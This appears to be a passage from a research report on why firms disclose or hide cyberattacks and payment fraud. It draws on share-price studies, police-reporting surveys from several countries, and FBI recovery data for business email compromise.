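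| | Disclosed by the firm | Withheld, then uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Share price after three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average severity, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Firm's own estimate of the damage, as a share of its market value | 0.62% | 1.81% |

The price changes are net of market-wide movements. The gap in prices is large, as one would expect if managers disclose mild attacks and hide bad ones. The other measures differ in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker. The difference in severity is only marginally significant, and the difference in damage, which is based on 32 firms, falls just short of marginal significance.

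Amir and colleagues used share prices to work out when a firm gains by disclosing an attack. A silent firm's shares should already carry a discount equal to the chance that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. A firm gains by disclosing any loss smaller than that discount and hiding any larger one, so the discount is also the threshold for disclosure. They used 3.56% as the average hidden loss. They assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, which makes the threshold twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. The chance that a silent firm is hiding an attack is then 1.44 ÷ 3.56, or about 40%.

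The 40% means that a firm does better to disclose an attack once investors put the chance that it is hiding one at about 40%. It is not the share of attacks that firms hide. Investors seldom have reason to suspect a particular company that strongly, which is why Amir and colleagues concluded that voluntary disclosure is rare. The figure depends on the assumptions: it is 45% with three-day price changes and 69% with the firms' own damage estimates, and it could be as low as 20% without the assumption that losses are evenly spread. The 0.72% fall is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Amir and colleagues calculated that the 40% is reliably above zero, but mainly by treating it as a proportion counted among 143 firms, which ignores how noisy the prices are.

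The main weakness of this evidence is that it leaves out hidden attacks that nobody uncovered. Suppose firms hide 50 mild attacks that would each cost 1% of their value and 50 severe ones that would each cost 5%. Outsiders then uncover a tenth of the mild attacks and half of the severe ones, since more customers notice a severe attack. The average loss is 3% across all the hidden attacks but 4.3% across the 30 that were uncovered. Withheld attacks could therefore look worse than disclosed ones even if firms ignored severity when deciding what to hide. The 47 cases can't show whether firms hide worse attacks or outsiders uncover worse attacks more often, and both may well be true.

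Amir and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing the known attacks in each industry with the totals in Verizon's yearly surveys, where most victims are anonymous. Their results barely changed. But the correction adjusts only for differences between industries, not between attacks within the same industry, and Verizon's totals leave out attacks that no investigator saw.

The count of 47 withheld attacks may also be too low. Jung and Kwon reasoned that managers who speak only after outsiders have learned the bad news, to say it is not as bad as feared, show that they had been withholding it. Some of the firms in the 86 "immaterial" cases may have done this.

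### Whether exposure costs more than honesty

In the inequality, the threat of exposure matters most if E is well above C. The larger fall in exposed firms' shares seems to show that it is, but part of that fall reflects worse attacks. Amir and colleagues tried to separate the punishment for hiding an attack from the damage the attack did. Among the 38 firms that published a damage estimate, shares of those that had withheld news of the attack fell about 2.3% more in three days than the damage explained. This effect was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant after 30 trading days.

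They also compared firms incorporated in states that require breach reports to the attorney general with firms incorporated elsewhere, since a state's law should affect whether a firm discloses a breach but not how much damage the breach does. In this comparison, they found no penalty for hiding itself. However, the estimated effect of withholding was strongly positive over three days and negative over 30, which suggests that the method is too imprecise to settle the question.

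If there is no penalty for hiding, E equals C, and the inequality reduces to R > (1 − p) × C. A firm with no money to recover then loses by disclosing unless exposure is certain. So a firm has an incentive to disclose only if it can recover money or if hiding is itself penalized.

Even if the whole gap in prices did reflect the choice to stay silent, silence could still cost shareholders less. The median firm that withheld an attack was worth $5.9 billion. A 0.72% fall after disclosure would cost its shareholders about $42 million, and a 3.56% fall after exposure would cost them about $210 million. If the firm has nothing to recover, silence therefore pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Amir and colleagues' industry figures imply that only about 5% of the breaches in Verizon's surveys became publicly known cases in their data. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of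 silence would be about $10.5 million, a quarter of the cost of disclosure. Listed companies probably face a higher chance, because many of the anonymous victims in the surveys are private firms.

Firms that withheld also had less to fear from outsiders. An average of 10 stock analysts followed them, against 14 for firms that disclosed, and they had more reported weaknesses in their financial controls. Executives' own financial stakes also seem to matter. Firms whose top executives held more stock and options relative to salary withheld 33% of attacks, against 23% at other firms, and these executives tended to withhold the more severe ones.

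### Share prices in later studies

Researchers have mostly found that share prices fall only slightly after a breach. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) cites Johnson, Kang and Lawson, who found an average fall of 0.37% around data breaches, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, who found that the effect of breaches on share prices weakened over time, and Campbell and colleagues, who found a consistent fall only when an attack exposed confidential information. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that shares of firms disclosing their first hack fell only briefly, and attributed the fall to a burst of investor attention.

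These averages come largely from cases that firms chose to announce. If managers hold back the worst attacks, the averages understate how much attacks lower share prices, and prices should fall further when disclosure is compulsory. In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, Block (2025) found a larger fall after 54 filings by 36 companies under an American rule that makes listed firms report serious cyber incidents. The shares fell by 3.07% on average from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Firms worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%.

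The comparison is rough. Block did not subtract market movements. The rule also covers only incidents that would matter to a reasonable investor, so share prices should fall further than in a sample that includes trivial incidents. He also appears to have sorted firms by their market value when he collected the data. A company whose shares had collapsed after its filing would then be more likely to count as small, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, a gap of nearly eight points is unlikely to come from this alone, and smaller firms probably do have more to lose by disclosing.

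Share prices are a poor guide to the effects of disclosing most payment fraud. A theft of $2 million from a company worth $5.9 billion is 0.03% of its value, and investors would not react to that alone. Many smaller victims have no traded shares. Their managers worry about customers, lenders and their own jobs, and studies of listed companies can provide little evidence of how serious those risks are.

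### Firms that disclose late

A firm can also delay disclosure. Amir and colleagues found that waiting costs little if the firm eventually announces the attack itself. In the 20 cases where a firm waited at least two weeks to disclose an attack, its shares rose 0.46% over 30 trading days. Shares fell 0.90% after prompter announcements, but the difference was not significant. Waiting looked expensive when outsiders broke the news. Shares fell 4.83% if the firm had known for more than two weeks and 1.30% if it had known for less, although there were only 47 such cases and the difference was marginally significant. A firm that thinks exposure is unlikely can therefore delay and still disclose later.

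A firm can also choose when to disclose. Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz compared the dates of more than 8,000 data leaks at listed American companies between 2008 and 2018 with the dates on which many companies published quarterly results. SoS-VO's *How Companies Time Data Leak Disclosures* reports that firms disclosed significantly more leaks on days when other news dominated the headlines. According to INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers*, such timing seems most common for severe breaches and those involving health or financial data. If firms do time disclosures this way, some of the small share price falls found in other studies may be due to busy news days rather than investor indifference.

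Slow disclosure may make a firm's shares riskier. Shaikh, Joseph and Kang examined 485 breach announcements by listed American companies between 2005 and 2018. According to NTU's *When a Data Breach Hits, Speed Matters More Than Ever* (2026), prices tended to recover within days, but firms that took longer to announce a breach had higher firm-specific risk, meaning their shares swung more for reasons unrelated to the wider market. NTU interprets this as investors penalizing delay. But complicated breaches also take longer to investigate and leave more uncertainty, so the delay may not be the cause.

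Managers can also profit by trading before the news comes out. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where firms withheld an attack. They found less of it where state law clearly required a report than where the law left more to managers' discretion.

Firms that can plausibly claim ignorance may also misstate when they learned of an attack. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, studied 250 serious incidents disclosed between 2010 and 2021 with a stated discovery date. Insiders' share sales jumped in the ten trading days before that date, then returned to normal. Extra sales averaging about $1 million preceded 24% of the incidents, and the sellers avoided a later 4.8% fall in the share price. Similar firms that had not been attacked showed no comparable jump. Some of the 24% will be coincidence,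 since executives sell shares for many reasons, but the overall pattern is hard to explain unless some managers knew earlier than their firms admitted.

Lin and She found the suspicious dates more often after severe incidents and at firms under pressure to meet a disclosure deadline. Foerderer recommends cutting the American deadline from 30 days to three. Deadlines often run from the discovery date that the firm itself reports, so a shorter deadline gives managers more reason to report a later date. Unless someone checks when the firm knew, the change may not bring disclosure much sooner.

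## How many deceived organizations report to the authorities, and which ones?

Most deceived organizations have no traded shares, so researchers cannot study their choices through stock prices. To find out how many go to the authorities, researchers can survey a random sample of organizations about what happened and whom they told. They can also obtain a list of victims that doesn't depend on the victims coming forward, such as a criminal gang's own records, and check how many had contacted the police. Surveys are common and cover many kinds of firm, but they depend on what respondents know and will admit. Victim lists avoid that problem, but investigators seldom get hold of them.

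### What surveys miss

For the Home Office's *Economic Crime Survey 2024*, the polling company Ipsos questioned 3,477 randomly chosen British businesses with at least one employee. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, acknowledges that the survey could miss frauds that a business never noticed, that junior staff never reported to the senior people Ipsos interviewed, or that respondents were unwilling to admit. Only two of the 3,477 chose "prefer not to say" when asked about paying or being asked for a bribe, but this is weak evidence that respondents were honest, because someone with something to hide can answer no.

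Even a large survey includes few businesses that reported fraud to the police. According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, 27% of the businesses surveyed had experienced fraud in the previous 12 months. Ipsos asked a random half of these victims about their latest fraud, and 458 could answer. Of those, 32% had told someone outside the business, and 21% of that group had told the police or another law enforcement agency. That is about 7% of the 458, or some 30 businesses. The 7% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

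Surveys offer almost no direct evidence on whether firms report frauds as large as Arup's, because so few of the businesses sampled have suffered one. If one business in 1,000 loses a seven-figure sum in a year, a sample of 3,477 will contain about three or four such businesses.

How a survey defines an incident can affect the reporting rate more than any of these factors. Statistics Canada counts only incidents that "impacted" the firm. One of its staff explained in the podcast *Eh Sayers Episode 22* that this excludes everyday events such as a phishing email that nobody clicked on. The Home Office counts a fake invoice that names the business even if nobody paid it. Only 22% of the frauds in its survey cost the business anything, even counting staff time. Firms have little reason to call the police about the rest, so a broad definition produces a low reporting rate.

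In 2020 the Home Office surveyed 5,000 British firms in sectors at particular risk of fraud, such as construction and finance, asking mainly about the previous three years. According to *Business fraud costs firms £16,000 for each incident*, a news article that appears to draw on this survey, one third of firms had reported their latest fraud to the police, about five times the share found in 2024. At least part of the gap is probably due to differences between the surveys, since respondents looking back over three years are more likely to remember serious frauds, and the later survey covered the whole private sector. The Home Office warns against comparing the two directly.

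### The rates side by side

Canada has repeatedly surveyed firms about whether they report cyber incidents to the police. *Profile of Canadian Businesses who Report Cybercrime to Police* (Wanamaker) analyzes answers from 10,794 firms about 2017, and *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (Statistics Canada, 2024) gives results for 2021 and 2023. The British government surveys organizations about cyber breaches every year. *When do businesses report cybercrime?* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) combines three rounds of that survey, and the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* covers a more recent round.

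Two other sources cover narrower groups. In *To report or not to report*, Matthijsse, van't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2025) questioned 189 Dutch freelancers and small and medium-sized firms that had suffered a ransomware attack. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked its members about the largest insider fraud each had recently investigated. The table also includes the FBI's figure for victims of the Hive ransomware gang, the only figure in the table that comes from a list of victims.

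| Place and period | Kind of event | Authority | Share of victims that reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | Cyber incident | Police | 9.6% |
| Canada, 2021 | Cyber incident that affected the firm | Police | 10% |
| Canada, 2023 | Cyber incident that affected the firm | Police | 13% |
| UK, 2018–2020 | Most disruptive breach or attack of the year | Any public authority | 8.0% |
| UK, 2025/26 | Most disruptive breach or attack of the year | Police, Action Fraud or National Crime Agency | 7% at most |
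| UK, 2024 | Latest fraud | Any law enforcement agency | About 7% |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Ransomware | Police | 17.5% made contact, 4.2% filed an official report |
| Many countries, 2022–2023 | Ransomware attack by Hive | Any law enforcement agency | About 20% |
| 143 countries, 2024–2025 | Largest insider fraud an examiner had investigated | Any law enforcement agency | 54% |

The 7% for British breaches is an upper limit. In that survey, 40% of businesses with a breach had told an outsider about the worst one. Of those that had told someone other than their own IT provider, 9% told Action Fraud, then the national reporting service for fraud and cybercrime, 6% told the police and 2% told the National Crime Agency. Some may have told more than one of these bodies, so at most 17% of this group told any of them. The group was at most 40% of businesses with a breach, so the total is at most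 about 7%.

In the surveys of ordinary firms, roughly one victim in ten goes to the police. Individuals report at similar rates. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites an estimate that victims reported one in seven frauds and one in fifteen computer crimes in the year to September 2024. According to *Investigating what promotes and deters Scottish cybercrime reporting* (Sikra, Renaud and Thomas, 2024), only 6.6% of people in Scotland whose bank details were stolen told the police.

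The share of Canadian firms that go to the police about an incident in a given year has hardly changed. In 2021, 18% of all firms said an incident had affected them, and 10% of those went to the police, which is 1.8% of all firms. In 2023 the figures were 16% and 13%, or 2.1%. Wanamaker's figures for 2017 also come to about 2%. The rise from 10% to 13% among affected firms may mean that firms became more willing to report, or that they stopped counting minor incidents they would never have reported.

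The 54% for insider fraud stands out because of how the ACFE collects its cases. Each examiner describes only their largest case, and only if the investigation is complete and the culprit reasonably certain. Such a firm has a suspect and evidence to give the police, which a firm deceived by a stranger overseas usually lacks. Also, 17% of the examiners work for law enforcement agencies, so their cases had presumably already reached the authorities. If all of them had, the rate among the remaining cases would be about 45%. The trend may be more informative than the level. Over the ten editions in which the ACFE has asked about referrals, the share of cases referred to law enforcement fell from 69% in 2008 to 54% in 2026.

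The Dutch study shows that what firms say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. Matthijsse and colleagues also presented an imaginary ransomware attack to 2,496 entrepreneurs who had never suffered one, and 92.2% said they would contact the police. Among real victims, 17.5% had done so. Part of the gap may arise because the real attacks were less severe. About 90% of the real victims had a backup, and most of those who could estimate their costs had lost less than €5,000, whereas half of the imaginary attacks hit a firm without a backup. But within the experiment, varying the size of the ransom, the existence of a backup and the threat to leak data did not significantly change the intention to go to the police, though with 92% already intending to go, there was little room for an effect.

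### Which victims report

Kemp and colleagues studied 1,965 British businesses that had suffered at least one incident. Of these, 39.5% had told someone outside the business about the most disruptive one, but only 8.0% had told a public authority. The researchers used logistic regression to find out what distinguished the businesses that reported. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the other factors constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means that a factor doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference.

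The table gives Kemp and colleagues' main results for the three rounds combined. They compared each type of crime with malware, which here covers viruses, spyware and ransomware. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Factor | Odds ratio for telling anyone outside | Odds ratio for telling a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked computers or bank account | 3.42* | 18.14* |
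| Criminals impersonated the business | 3.09* | 13.88* |
| Fraudulent emails or websites | 1.85* | 5.24* |
| Attack on website or online service | 1.63 | 4.69* |
| Incident had a negative outcome | 1.77* | 2.80* |
| Business gives security high priority | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| Outside firm manages security | 2.12* | 1.62 |
| Own staff manage security | 0.63* | 2.13 |
| Business has cyber insurance | 1.16 | 0.91 |

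The type of crime has the largest effect on whether a business reports. The odds of telling a public authority are 13.88 times as high for businesses that criminals have impersonated as for similar businesses hit by malware. If 1% of malware victims reported, about 12% of impersonated businesses would. The ratio is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 5.6 to 43, because only about 130 of the 1,621 businesses in the model (8%) reported, and few of those reports concerned malware.

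This result does not quite show that firms are keen to report being deceived, because the survey category covers criminals who pose as the business in emails or online, and they may be deceiving its customers instead of its staff. A business whose customers were deceived has done nothing embarrassing, and those customers may already be complaining, so it has little to lose by reporting. The fraudulent email category is closer to the deceptions that concern payment departments, but it also includes emails that fooled nobody.

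Organizations were also more likely to report incidents that did harm. Kemp and colleagues say that incidents with a negative outcome were 77% more likely to reach an outsider, but the 77% is an increase in the odds, not the probability. If 40% of harmless incidents reach an outsider, an odds ratio of 1.77 implies that about 54% of harmful ones do, an increase of about a third. Few harmless incidents reach public authorities, so the odds ratio for those reports is closer to the ratio of probabilities, and harmful incidents were between two and three times as likely to reach an authority.

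The evidence that businesses report more when they give security a high priority is weaker. When Kemp and colleagues used only the 2018 and 2019 rounds, which allowed them to control for staff training and preparedness, businesses that rated security a high priority had 3.76 times the odds of telling a public authority. Across all three rounds, the odds ratio was 1.88 and not significant. Wanamaker similarly found that Canadian firms with more risk-management procedures and more formal training were more likely to go to the police. Such firms may know better where to report, be better at noticing serious incidents, or be more inclined to tell an interviewer that they did the right thing. Neither study can separate these explanations.

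Businesses with an outside security firm had twice the odds of telling an outsider, partly because the firm itself counts as an outsider and received 36% of the reports. Having such a firm had no clear effect on reports to public authorities. If anything, businesses whose own staff managed security seemed more likely to report to one. Businesses that pay a contractor to clean up may feel that calling the contractor counts as reporting the incident.

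Larger firms in Canada report more often. In 2017, 15.0% of affected firms with 250 or more staff went to the police, compared with 8.4% of those with fewer than 50. In 2023 the figures were 16% and 12%. Kemp and colleagues found no effect of size in Britain, but their plausible ratios for large firms range from 0.11 to 5.72, so they could not have detected a difference as small as Canada's.

### Hive's victims

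Only about 20% of the victims of the ransomware gang Hive reported to law enforcement, according to Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director. Hive had attacked hospitals, schools and companies in more than 80 countries. The FBI had secret access to the gang's network from July 2022 until it shut Hive down in January 2023, so it could see whom the gang was attacking, and it gave victims the keys to unlock their files.

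This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the FBI learned about the victims from the attackers. The list included organizations that would never have admitted an attack to an interviewer, and the FBI could check what they had reported instead of relying on their memory. The similar rate in the Dutch survey is also reassuring, though with 189 victims, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 23%, rather than the 17.5% it found.

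The Hive figure also has weaknesses. Wray gave a rounded share without the counts behind it. Some victims abroad may have told police forces that did not pass the report to the FBI. Other victims may not have reported because the FBI called them first. Hive was also only one gang, and its victims were not a random sample of organizations hit by ransomware.

The figure's implications for payment fraud are less clear. A fraudulent payment is easier to hide than a ransomware attack, which should lower the reporting rate. But a quick report may help a firm recover the money, while the police can seldom unlock encrypted files. Earlier research cited by Matthijsse and colleagues suggests that the prospect of recovery may matter more. Dutch companies reported between 13% and 16.7% of ransomware attacks to the police, compared with 28.2% of online marketplace frauds and 50% of identity thefts.

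In the 2024 British survey, only about 7% of defrauded businesses told law enforcement, but most of the frauds caused no financial loss. About 31% of the defrauded businesses lost money to fraudsters during the year. If all the businesses that told law enforcement were among them, about 22% of the businesses with losses did so (7 ÷ 31). This is the upper limit, and the true rate is probably lower, because some businesses will have reported failed attempts. The British rate for frauds with losses could therefore be close to the Hive figure, but is unlikely to be much above it.

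### The reasons organizations give

Several of the surveys asked organizations why they had not reported. The next table groups their answers, and respondents could usually give more than one reason. A dash means the source gives no figure for that reason.

| Reason | UK breaches, 2025/26 | Canada, 2017 | Canada, 2023 | Dutch ransomware, 2023 | Insider fraud, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too minor | 72% | 29% | 35% | – | – |
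| Handled internally | 3% | 52% | 55% | 49%, including with outside help | 51% (internal discipline) |
| Handled by an IT consultant | – | 33% | 31% | – | – |
| Police would not act or care | – | 19% | – | 18% | – |
| Reporting would make no difference | 5% | – | – | – | – |
| Did not know whom to tell | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| Did not think of the police | – | 24% | – | – | – |
| Fear of bad publicity | – | – | – | – | 35% |

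By far the most common reason British organizations gave for not reporting, for both breaches and fraud, was that the incident was too minor. This is mostly believable, since the median cost of a British business's worst breach was £0, and 95% of businesses put the cost at £4,000 or less. But an incident that is minor to one firm can still matter to the police. One firm may spot a fake invoice that another firm pays, and the police cannot link the two if neither reports. Organizations also seem to decide for themselves what is serious enough to report. In interviews for the breaches survey, they often had only informal criteria, and the main triggers for reporting were large financial losses and exposed personal data.

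Canadian and Dutch firms most often said they didn't report because they had handled the incident internally, but only 3% of British firms gave this reason. The gap probably comes more from the wording of the questions than from national habits, since a firm that fixed a small problem itself could truthfully say either that it handled the problem or that the problem was minor. Larger Canadian firms gave this reason more often than small ones (70% against 50%), presumably because they have staff who can deal with an incident. It should be less common after a fraudulent payment than after a computer infection, because an IT department can't get the money back.

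Among British businesses that had not reported a fraud, 16% thought they would not benefit from reporting it, and 12% expected no further action. They may well be right about the police, but telling a bank can be more useful. Of the businesses that had lost money to fraudsters, 48% recovered all of it and another 8% recovered some, for example through a refund or an insurance payout. Among businesses that told an outsider about a fraud, 41% told their bank and 21% told law enforcement.

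Deceived organizations that go to their bank may recover only part of the loss. In a Scottish case that Sikra and colleagues describe, a criminal posing as an executive of Peebles Media Group tricked an employee into transferring £200,000. The bank refunded £85,000, and the company sued the employee for £107,984. Once a bank has paid, victims may see no point in telling anyone else, and Sikra and colleagues note that individual victims in Scotland often assumed that the bank would report the crime. If firms assume the same, banks will know about many payment frauds that are missing from police records.

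**Some firms did not think of reporting or did not know whom to tell.** Unlike firms that gave other reasons, they never weighed whether reporting was worthwhile. In Canada, 24% of firms that had not gone to the police had not thought of it, and small firms were more likely to say so than large ones (25% against 15%). In Britain, 10% of businesses did not know whom to tell. One English charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice told interviewers it had not known it had to report the payment. Only about a third of British businesses have written guidance on whom to notify (34%) or on when to report to outsiders (32%). Guidance is inexpensive and could plausibly increase reporting by firms that have no objection to it.

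**Fear of bad publicity** is not the most common reason for staying silent in any of the surveys in the table, though people often assume it is the main one. It is not among the seven reasons Wanamaker lists in her results, or among the four most common in the British breaches survey. It did come first in the ACFE's 2018 edition. *Fewer Organizations Referring Fraud to Law Enforcement* (Security Magazine, 2018) reports that, among cases that had not gone to the police, 38% involved fear of publicity and 33% involved a belief that internal discipline was enough. By 2026 internal discipline had risen to 51% and fear of publicity had fallen to 35%.

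Even so, the ACFE's results suggest that publicity matters a good deal in large frauds. The leading reason in its list, internal discipline, does not apply to most deceptions by outsiders, because an employer cannot discipline a stranger. Without that reason, fear of publicity would rank first. The examiners who answered were also describing an organization's motives, which is easier than admitting to one's own. A manager who stayed quiet to protect the firm's name may well tell an interviewer that the incident was too small to report. This could be why reputational fears rank higher in vendor polls of security staff, who are often describing someone else's decision.

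The ranking of reasons for not reporting therefore seems to depend on the size of the loss. Many frauds and breaches cost a few hundred pounds or nothing, and firms that don't report these mostly see no need to. The ACFE's cases are much larger, and its figures imply that fear of publicity was at least part of the reason that about 16% of them were not referred to the police (35% of the 46% that nobody referred). No comparable survey covers large frauds by outsiders, for which the share could be higher.

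## Why do firms report business email compromise to the FBI?

Most organizations that keep quiet about a fraud or breach say that it was too minor or that they dealt with it themselves. Neither reason fits a firm that has just wired $500,000 to an impostor. An American firm also has a practical reason to report the fraud, because the FBI can sometimes get a bank to freeze the money before the criminal withdraws it. Firms file these reports on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

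### What happens after the payment

According to IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the victim should first call its own bank, which can send a recall asking the receiving bank to return the payment. IC3 also tells victims to request a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if it returns the money and someone later disputes the return. The receiving bank may not have to cooperate. Law360's *Strategies For Wire Fraud Prevention As Risk Is On The Rise* explains that American law gives companies only limited rights to reverse a wire transfer, though they have more rights over automated clearing house (ACH) payments, commonly used for payroll and bills.

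The firm should then file an IC3 complaint with the details of the payment and the receiving account. Software forwards viable complaints to IC3's Recovery Asset Team, whose staff check that they are complete and meet certain thresholds. If the money went to an American account, the team asks a contact at the receiving bank to freeze the money. The FBI calls this the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. If the victim knows the money has already moved to a second account, the team can ask for a freeze there too.

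When a transfer went abroad, the team forwards the case to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks (IC3, *International Kill Chain Process*). FinCEN contacts its counterpart in the receiving country, which may be able to stop the payment under its own laws. FinCEN does not take requests directly from victims, so the victim or its bank must first file a complaint with law enforcement (FinCEN, 2026). In 2019 the FBI also required that the transfer was for at least $50,000 and made within the past 72 hours, and that the bank had already started a recall, according to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019) from ALTA, a trade association for title insurers.

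When the FBI publicizes successful recoveries, it describes the victims in general terms, such as "a city government office in Oregon", so a complaint is unlikely to expose a firm unless the case reaches court.

### Why hours matter

A bank can only freeze money that is still in the account. Criminals usually try to move it quickly through money mules, people who pass on stolen funds, sometimes without knowing it. In a sample of bank reports about BEC in 2017, 73% of the payments went to accounts in the United States, according to FinCEN's *Manufacturing and Construction Top Targets for Business Email Compromise* (2019). FinCEN thinks mules probably controlled most of these accounts and that the money was on its way elsewhere. FinCEN says it has the best chance of stopping a transfer that is reported to law enforcement within 72 hours.

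The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, describes two linked cases. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property wired more than $1.3 million to a criminal posing as the title company. After the victim complained to IC3, it asked for a freeze on the receiving account. It then learned that the account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told by the scammer to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment and the sending bank was able to recall it, so the Oregon office benefited from someone else's report.

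In a third case, from August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their attorneys. They told their bank, and the real attorneys tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers complained to IC3, the receiving bank told the team that the full amount was still in the account and on hold. The FBI publicizes its successes, but this case shows that a complaint can get an answer when private requests fail.

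A firm whose customer records are stolen has no equivalent reason to report. The thief keeps a copy whatever the police do, so the expected recovery, R in the inequality for when reporting is worthwhile, is close to zero from the start. A report may also lead to questions about the firm's security.

### What the 2025 figures show

The FBI's annual report gives these figures for BEC:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
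|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

Complaints rose by 16% in 2025 and losses by 10%. The figures cannot show whether criminals deceived more victims or more victims complained.

The kill chain figures cover frauds of all types, not only BEC:

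| Destination of the money | Cases | Amount sent | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The 58% is a poor guide to what a typical BEC victim gets back. The kill chain handled at most 14% or so of the year's BEC complaints. That is 3,362 cases at most, since at least 538 of its 3,900 cases were other frauds against people aged 60 or over. IC3 also selects cases where the victim supplied full details and the transfer met its thresholds, which probably favors those with a better chance of success.

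Frozen money also doesn't always reach the victim. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN's program for money sent abroad received reports of $362.6 million in transfers. Foreign authorities froze $182.2 million of this, and victims got back $95.5 million, or 26% of the amount reported. Victims may still get back some of the rest, since returning money takes time. Over the program's life, they have received about 56% of the money frozen.

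Finally, some of the money would have come back without the FBI, because the victim's bank sends its own recall request. By FinCEN's averages, a firm that wires $1 million abroad and reports in time can expect to recover about $280,000 (50% is frozen, and 56% of that is returned). The benefit of telling the FBI is that amount minus whatever the bank could have recovered alone. Nobody has published an estimate of this benefit, and the home buyers' case suggests it could be anything from nothing to the whole $280,000.

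### Whether the prospect of recovery drives reporting

If firms report mainly to get their money back, they should report large thefts more often than small ones and recent thefts more often than old ones. The average kill chain case in 2025 involved about $298,000, more than twice the average loss in a BEC complaint, which fits the prediction about size. The 655 cases from organizations in critical sectors, such as energy and health care, averaged about $399,000. But IC3's thresholds may exclude smaller cases, which would raise these averages whatever the victims' motives. Firms may also report large losses because they consider them serious, as British businesses told interviewers, even if they have little hope of recovering the money.

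The FBI's annual figures don't show how long victims of business email compromise waited before complaining, and they cover only victims who reported. If few complaints were about month-old thefts, firms might be finding most thefts quickly, or they might be keeping quiet about the ones they find late.

Firms that hire fake employees offer a rough comparison, because they usually have no single payment to recall. The FBI says that North Korea has reportedly sent out thousands of people to get remote technology jobs under false identities, and that IC3 complaints helped it identify "dozens" of victim companies, far fewer than the 24,768 BEC complaints. This gap is consistent with firms reporting BEC to recover their money, but it could also arise because many employers never discover the impostor and there are probably far more BEC frauds than fake employees.

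The creation of the Recovery Asset Team in February 2018 provides a better test. If the prospect of recovering money leads victims to report, BEC complaints should have risen faster once the FBI had staff dedicated to freezing payments. The complaint counts come from IC3's annual reports, and the last column gives the number of BEC reports banks sent to FinCEN.

| Year | BEC complaints | Change | Change in all IC3 complaints | Banks' reports of BEC |
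|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 12,005 | – | – | Nearly 6,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | +31% | +1% | Over 11,000 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | +30% | +17% | Nearly 14,000 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | +17% | +33% | – |

BEC complaints grew no faster in the team's first year than in the year before, and more slowly in its second. They grew much faster than other complaints in 2017, but the gap shrank in 2018, and in 2019 other complaints grew faster. Banks' reports, which don't depend on a victim's willingness to contact the FBI, rose by roughly 27% in 2018, close to the 30% rise in complaints. If the team had persuaded many otherwise silent victims to come forward, complaints should have grown clearly faster than banks' reports.

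The FBI believed the team had made a difference. Reported losses from all online crime nearly doubled in 2018, and an FBI spokeswoman named better reporting as a key reason, according to AARP's *Cybercrimes Cost Americans $2.7 Billion in 2018* (2019). She said that since February local police and private firms had been sending victims of domestic fraud exclusively to the FBI and urging them to report, so that the FBI might help recover their money. BEC losses nearly doubled that year, from $675 million to almost $1.3 billion, but they had also nearly doubled the year before, from $360 million, before the team existed.

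These numbers do not rule out an effect. The FBI was already recovering money before 2018. In IC3's *2016 Internet Crime Report*, the Boston office describes getting back a $1.8 million wire after IC3 alerted it, and FinCEN's program for transfers abroad was running by then. The team therefore expanded a service that some victims already used, so any jump in complaints would be smaller. Many firms may also not have heard of the team for a year or two. But later figures don't show a strong response either. The team handled 1,307 domestic cases in 2019, according to IC3's *2019 Internet Crime Report*, and 3,574 in 2025, while BEC complaints were only 4% higher in 2025 than in 2019. Over the same period, the share of the money it recovered or froze fell from 79% to 61%, although this may be partly because it handles a growing number of other frauds. In 2025 these included more bank account takeovers,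 in which a criminal can send 50 or more payments to different banks at once.

The spokeswoman's account also suggests that some victims may file a complaint because a bank or local police officer tells them to, without calculating what they will get back. The instruction helps firms that don't know whom to tell. The effect of a bank's instruction is hard to separate from the hope of a refund, since the bank presumably mentions the refund.

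### Insurance conditions

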